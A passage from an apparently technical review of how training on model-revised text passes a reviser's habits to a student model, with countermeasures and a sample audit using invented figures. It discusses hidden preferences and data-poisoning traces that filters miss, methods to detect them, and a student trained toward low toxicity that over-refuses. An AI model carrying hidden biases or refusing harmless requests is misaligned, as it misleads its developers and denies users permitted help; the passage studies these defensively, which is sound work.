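The usual reply to warnings about collapse is that developers keep their old data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many of the most alarming results come from experiments that discard old data and train each model only on its predecessor's output. Average error can then grow without limit. If each generation's output instead accumulates alongside the original data, error stays bounded, even as the original data's share shrinks toward zero. They still expect some rare content to disappear, and consider it unclear how much.

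Later work hasn't settled whether keeping real data in the training set prevents collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists accumulation among the remedies, but also warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start a collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable with enough real data, but also a contrary result in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed.

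Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, while another group took the leveling off as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) presents a theory in which a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data traces back only to stable sources. A frozen reviser working on a fixed set of drafts would probably count as stable, but a chain of students that revise for one another might not. A stable source can still be biased, though, and a frozen reviser adds the same habits to the data every time.

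Original data should therefore limit carry-over less reliably than it limits collapse. In the worked example, suppose original drafts make up a fifth of the text after every round. The advice then settles where

p = 0.8 × (0.5p + 30) + 0.2 × 10

which gives about 43% instead of 60%. If half of the text is original, it settles at about 27%. Accumulation works differently. Pooling the original drafts with the first three rounds gives an average of about 37%, but if each new round revises the latest text, the average keeps climbing toward 60% as the originals become a smaller part of the pool. On this model, a fixed share of original text reduces carry-over permanently, and accumulation only delays it.

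There is little direct evidence on repeated revision. *Can AI Retrain Itself Into a Bias Loop?* describes experiments with GPT-2 in which preserving original data and accumulating data each reduced both bias amplification and model collapse. Different sets of neurons drove the two problems, which supports treating them separately. However, the experiments did not involve a separate reviser, and results from a small 2019 model are weak evidence about current pipelines.

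The original text also has to lack the habit in question. In Constitutional AI's training data, the same assistant wrote both the everyday answers and the revisions. The everyday answers could therefore preserve skills that the revisions lacked while giving the student more examples of that assistant's style.

### Public text that models have already rewritten

A developer who never uses a reviser may still train on revised text, because people use models to polish what they publish. *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* (2023) raised an early concern that models' preferences in vocabulary, tone and flow could reinforce themselves through later training data. Models have apparently already learned from web text which style goes with which assistant's name.

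Rewriting only part of a collection can change it noticeably. Van Nuenen's rewriting raised the share of stories containing a dash from 26% to 72%. If people rewrote 30% of a website's stories this way, about 40% of all its stories would contain a dash (0.7 × 26 + 0.3 × 72).

Research on model collapse mostly divides text into real and synthetic. *ForTIFAI* (2025), for instance, lets both kinds accumulate while the real share falls, and counts the generations until performance drops below a threshold. A person's story polished by a model fits neither category, because the events are the person's but much of the phrasing is the model's. The story's unusual facts may survive while its style moves toward the model's, and a test for lost facts would miss that change.

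Developers also struggle to measure how much of this text they have. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse describe its effects on models but give no way to tell whether an unlabeled collection is contaminated. Without an estimate of the rewritten share, a developer can't tell how strongly each new generation of public text pulls a model toward earlier models' habits.

The variety of models in public use may weaken that pull. If two revisers with rates of 60% and 20% each rewrote half of the text, the advice would settle at 40%. Differences between revisers therefore partly cancel, but shared habits, such as the style changes common to van Nuenen's three models, remain.

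## Ways to reduce carry-over

A developer can limit carry-over by choosing the reviser carefully, restricting its edits, checking what it wrote and changing how the student trains. Most experiments on these measures tested text quality or the student's skills, so how the measures affect inherited traits often has to be inferred.

### Testing and choosing the reviser

The check that takes the least work is to compare candidate revisers before any training. The developer gives each one the same few hundred drafts, with the pipeline's own principles and prompt, and counts how often a habit appears before and after revision. If one reviser advises consulting a professional in 40% of 400 revisions and another does so in 20%, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so even a test this small can distinguish them. For sycophancy, the developer should also test the drafter,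 because the preference-pair study linked a student's sycophancy to the ratio between the two writers' rates.

Counting works for visible habits such as stock phrases and refusals, but it would miss a hidden preference. Using a reviser with a different base model from the student's is a better precaution against hidden preferences, because they passed far more weakly between model families than within one. The student can still learn what ordinary wording conveys, however. In the data-poisoning work that Jürß and Liò discuss, filters didn't reliably remove such traces even when the researchers specified what to look for.

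An unrelated reviser can also damage the student's skills. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about how to reason, such as reasoning in Chinese. Training on complete GPT-5 answers lowered its score on 400 olympiad mathematics problems from 61% to 43%. They attribute the loss to the mismatch between GPT-5's way of reasoning and Qwen's. De la Fuente and Conmy found that GPT-4.1's rewrites reduced a Qwen student's science accuracy more than another Qwen model's rewrites did. A loss of skill at least shows up on ordinary benchmarks, so a developer could start with an unrelated reviser and switch if scores fall.

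### Edit-only prompts

A developer can also forbid the reviser to change anything the critique doesn't mention. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, a method for training models that judge answers, used a prompt of this kind in October 2026. The editor receives a question, two candidate answers and a critique. The prompt forbids it to answer the question itself and sets these rules:

1. Exception: if the critique calls something factually or mathematically wrong, the editor may replace that piece of information, without adding explanation or context.
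2. Default: the editor must leave everything else alone unless the critique explicitly orders a change, even if it notices other errors or poor style.
3. Re-check: before replying, the editor must confirm that the critique mentions the content it has modified.
4. Return format: the editor returns one complete answer. If the critique calls for no change, it returns the preferred candidate in full, or the first candidate if the critique has no preference.

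The first three rules come from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). In the wasps' nest example, they would rule out the greeting and the remark about pollinators. On a strict reading, they would also rule out the wasp foam, because the critique contained an objection to gasoline but no substitute for it. The user would then get no usable advice. Edit-only prompts therefore suit drafts with isolated faults better than drafts that are harmful throughout.

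Both papers used the prompt to measure how useful critiques were, and neither trained a student on the edited answers. In the earlier paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro edited answers by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 62.9% to 68.4%. Gemini could presumably have solved many more of the problems itself, which suggests that it mostly followed the ban on answering. But picking the best of eight unedited answers had already reached 67.6%, so the edits may have added little.

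An edit-only prompt limits the reviser's habits, but it gives the critic's mistakes and preferences more influence. The editor can no longer ignore bad critiques, which Gemini mostly did in Tanveer's experiment.

Some models edit too much even when told not to, as Abdulhai and colleagues found when they asked models for minimal edits. *Reviser* (2026) presents a small model that edits text by moving a cursor, and reports that three small chat models rewrote almost every text they received. On requests to make biased wording neutral, the cursor model scored 66.5 and 68.7 at two sizes, while models that regenerated the whole text scored 49.0 and 57.2. Returning the text unchanged would have scored 69.1, so much of the cursor model's advantage came from editing less. The models that regenerated the whole text were better at correcting grammar. *HyperEdit* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses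 excessive editing by concentrating an editor's training on the passages that should change.

### Training only on the edits

Yakovleva and colleagues also tried restricting what the student learns from. Qwen wrote a solution, and an editor (GPT-5 or a script, depending on the instruction) found the first place where it broke the instruction. The editor replaced as few tokens as possible, fewer than two on average. Qwen continued from the corrected text, and the cycle repeated until the solution complied. The student then trained to produce the editor's replacement tokens, while a penalty kept its other predictions close to the original model's.

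| What Qwen3-32B trained on | Reasoning instructions followed | Olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13% | 61% |
| Complete GPT-5 answers | 92% | 43% |
| Its own edited solutions, every token | 40% | 61% |
| Only the edits, from a fixed set | 87% | 57% |
| Only the edits, renewed during training | 97% | 59% |

Qwen kept its mathematical skills even when trained on every token of the edited solutions, probably mainly because it had written most of the text itself. Training only on the edited tokens taught the instructions much more effectively.

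GPT-5 contributed so few words that its style was unlikely to carry over to the student, although the researchers didn't test for style. The method requires the student to write the drafts and works best on faults that a few words can fix. Cold or evasive advice would usually need a longer rewrite, so more of the editor's habits could carry over.

### Several revisers and human drafts

Dividing the drafts among several revisers weakens habits that only one of them has, but keeps those they share. It also doesn't guarantee moderate results. When Shimabucoro and colleagues trained LLaMa2-7B on answers drawn at random from five models, its own answers grew from 196 tokens to 344. When the training answers came only from LLaMa2-7B, its answers shrank to 184 tokens. The models wrote these training answers from scratch, and revisers working from a common draft might differ less. A developer who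 mixes revisers should record which one wrote each revision, to make it easier to trace a habit that later appears in the student.

Human-written drafts keep a drafting model's habits out of the data. They also give a reviser more to change, as van Nuenen's rewritten stories showed, so they probably help most when combined with an edit-only prompt. Their main drawback is the time people spend writing them.

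### Finding unrequested edits

After revision, a developer can compare each draft with its revision, list the edits and ask a judge which principle or critique called for each one. Reversing an unrequested edit is usually better than deleting the example, which can leave gaps in the data. The judge is the least reliable part of this check, since judges often disagree about compliance and can miss altered claims. The developer also needs to count each kind of edit across the whole dataset, because a judge has little reason to object to a single "Great question!"

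This kind of check finds only edits that a judge can recognize, and content filters didn't stop hidden preferences in the paraphrase experiments.

A hidden topic may be easier to find in the dataset as a whole than in any single answer. Jürß and Liò used an encoder, a model that turns a text a into a list of numbers φ(a) representing its meaning. For each prompt, they subtracted the average for reference models' answers, then averaged the differences over the dataset:

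Φ = average of [ φ(answer) − average of φ(reference answers) ]

They then looked up the 20 terms closest to Φ in a large vocabulary of possible topics. When the references came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, these terms included one related to the true bias in 97% of cases and one related to a given wrong bias in 7%. When the references came from two other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method often identified only the general subject, confusing Reagan with Stalin, for example, and it can't distinguish praise from criticism. The teachers had written every answer under the bias, so a milder or rarer bias would be harder to find.

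In a revision pipeline, another reviser's versions of the same drafts could be the references. Subtracting them should remove most of the drafts' content and much of the instructed change, leaving what is specific to the first reviser. This use is an inference from the fresh-answer results.

### Choosing samples by a measured trait

A developer can also generate several revisions of each draft and keep the one that scores best on a chosen trait. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested this with fresh answers and called it "active inheritance", in contrast to the passive kind. For each prompt, they collected answers from the same five models and trained one student on the answer with the best score and another on an answer picked at random. These are the results for LLaMa2-7B:

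| Trait selected for | Before training | Random choice | Best-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Varied vocabulary | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Long answers, in tokens | 196 | 344 | 326 |

Selection greatly reduced toxicity, but selecting the longest answers produced a student that wrote slightly less than the one trained on random answers. Without that comparison, the rise from 196 to 326 tokens would have looked like an effect of selecting for length.

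Selecting for one trait can also bring in another. After training on the least toxic answers, one student model responded to a crude opening by declining to use profanity and recommending respectful dialogue. A developer who selected revisions this way could reduce toxicity but increase over-refusal. Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not monitor such side effects. The method also multiplies the compute needed for generation by the number of candidates.

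### Rewriting the revisions in a plain style

A second model can rewrite all the revisions in one neutral style. The caveman rewrites show that a drastic change of style can remove most of what leads some students to call themselves Claude. But the second model has its own signature and leanings, and Tang and Yen found that the choice of paraphraser can change a student's safety decisions. An extra rewrite makes sense only if the second model has passed the same tests as the first, and even then it could change the meaning further.

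### Predicting the effect on the student

Screening can use the student model itself to estimate what a dataset will do. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Let v be that direction, and let h(x, y) be the student's average activation when it processes prompt x and answer y. A simple score for revisions y′ of drafts y is

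average of v · [ h(x, y′) − h(x, y) ]

A positive score means the revisions lean further toward the trait than the drafts do. Running the same calculation on a second reviser's output would help separate the reviser's contribution from the change it was instructed to make. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished OLMo 3 chat model. A developer might therefore be able to use one vector throughout a student's training, though steering a model is a different task from screening its data.

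*From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the broader task of predicting unintended behavior before training, on the grounds that neither people nor frontier models can reliably spot the signals by reading the data. According to Jürß and Liò, its method inserts a dataset's average activation into the base model as it runs. Both this method and persona vectors need access to the student's internals, and a persona vector covers only a trait the developer already suspects.

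These scores seem better suited to accepting or rejecting a whole batch than to removing individual examples. In the preference-pair study, removing individual examples did not reduce sycophancy.

### Human data and the choice of training method

Mixing human-written answers into the training data dilutes both the reviser's habits and the requested improvement. In the preference leakage experiments, no share of teacher-written text was found below which leakage disappeared. Human answers also have side effects, such as making OLMo call itself a GPT model more often.

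The choice between SFT and DPO depends partly on which trait the developer is worried about. In earlier experiments, DPO showed less preference leakage than SFT but increased sycophancy more. None of those experiments used revisions.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compared the two methods on actual revisions. GPT-4-turbo made minimal improvements to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts, and also answered the same prompts from scratch. The revisions had a 43% overlap in tokens with the drafts, and the fresh answers had 24%. The researchers trained Llama on each set and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. On the August 2024 version, the average changes in score were:

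| Training method | Revisions | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, with Llama's drafts rejected | +2.8 | −4.4 |
| SFT | +0.9 | +2.7 |

They attribute the poor DPO result with fresh answers to irrelevant differences within each pair, which the student learns along with the relevant ones. By the same reasoning, lighter edits should reduce carry-over under DPO, because each pair then contains fewer unrequested differences. SFT on the revisions also lengthened the student's answers by about 6,100 characters, compared with about 970 for DPO. An increase that large suggests that some of the SFT student's answers ran on without ending.

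Light edits also make it likelier that DPO will lower the chosen answer's probability. To prevent this, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose a loss called APO-zero that pushes the two probabilities in opposite directions. With r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], it is

−σ( r(chosen) ) + σ( r(rejected) )

With this loss, the revisions raised the score by 4.4 points. But the loss still doesn't distinguish requested edits from unrequested ones. In one published example, GPT-4-turbo corrected a count of Paris restaurants and also praised the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". It had instructions to make answers more engaging, so even a person might struggle to say whether the praise was requested.

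### A small audit

A developer could measure carry-over from one reviser, A, by comparing it with a reviser from another model family, B. Both revise the same 10,000 drafts using the same principles and critiques, once with the pipeline's normal prompt and once with an edit-only prompt. If either reviser fails on a draft, the developer drops that draft from every dataset. The developer then trains five versions of the student, three times each, from the same starting model with the same settings.

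Before training, the developer writes down which traits to measure and how:

- the share of answers that advise consulting a professional, and other counts of style
- the share of harmless XSTest requests that the student refuses
- how often it abandons a correct answer, both when the user names a wrong answer and when the user only expresses doubt
- the name it gives for itself, and its choices on a few preference questions

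Any judge should come from a different model family than either reviser. The developer should run the tests with and without the system prompt used in training, because a preference may appear only when that prompt is present.

These invented results for the advice to consult a professional extend the earlier example:

| Student trained on | Advice in the training text | Advice in the student's answers |
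|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 10% | 12% |
| A's revisions, normal prompt | 40% | 33% |
| B's revisions, normal prompt | 20% | 19% |
| A's revisions, edit-only prompt | 24% | 22% |
| B's revisions, edit-only prompt | 18% | 18% |

With the normal prompt, the 14-point difference between A's and B's students counts as carry-over if it clearly exceeds the variation between runs. A difference in the other direction would count too. With the edit-only prompt, the difference is 4 points, so that prompt removed 10 of the 14 points. Comparing only A's students under the two prompts would have given a reduction of 11 points, because the edit-only prompt also changed what B wrote.

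Suppose runs of the same version typically differ from their average by 2 points. With three runs per version, a difference between two versions has to exceed about 4.5 points to be convincing. The 14 points are well above that, but the remaining 4 could be due to chance.

B's student gives the advice 7 points more often than the student trained on drafts. The increase could come from the principles or from a habit that A and B share. To find out which, the developer can ask both revisers to rewrite some drafts without any principle. If they still add the advice, at least part of the increase comes from a shared habit.

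An audit that measures 20 traits will probably flag at least one by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the developer should repeat any surprising result with new training runs. Finding no difference is also less reassuring if the real dataset will be much larger, since Dong and colleagues found that most preferences showed up clearly only with more data.
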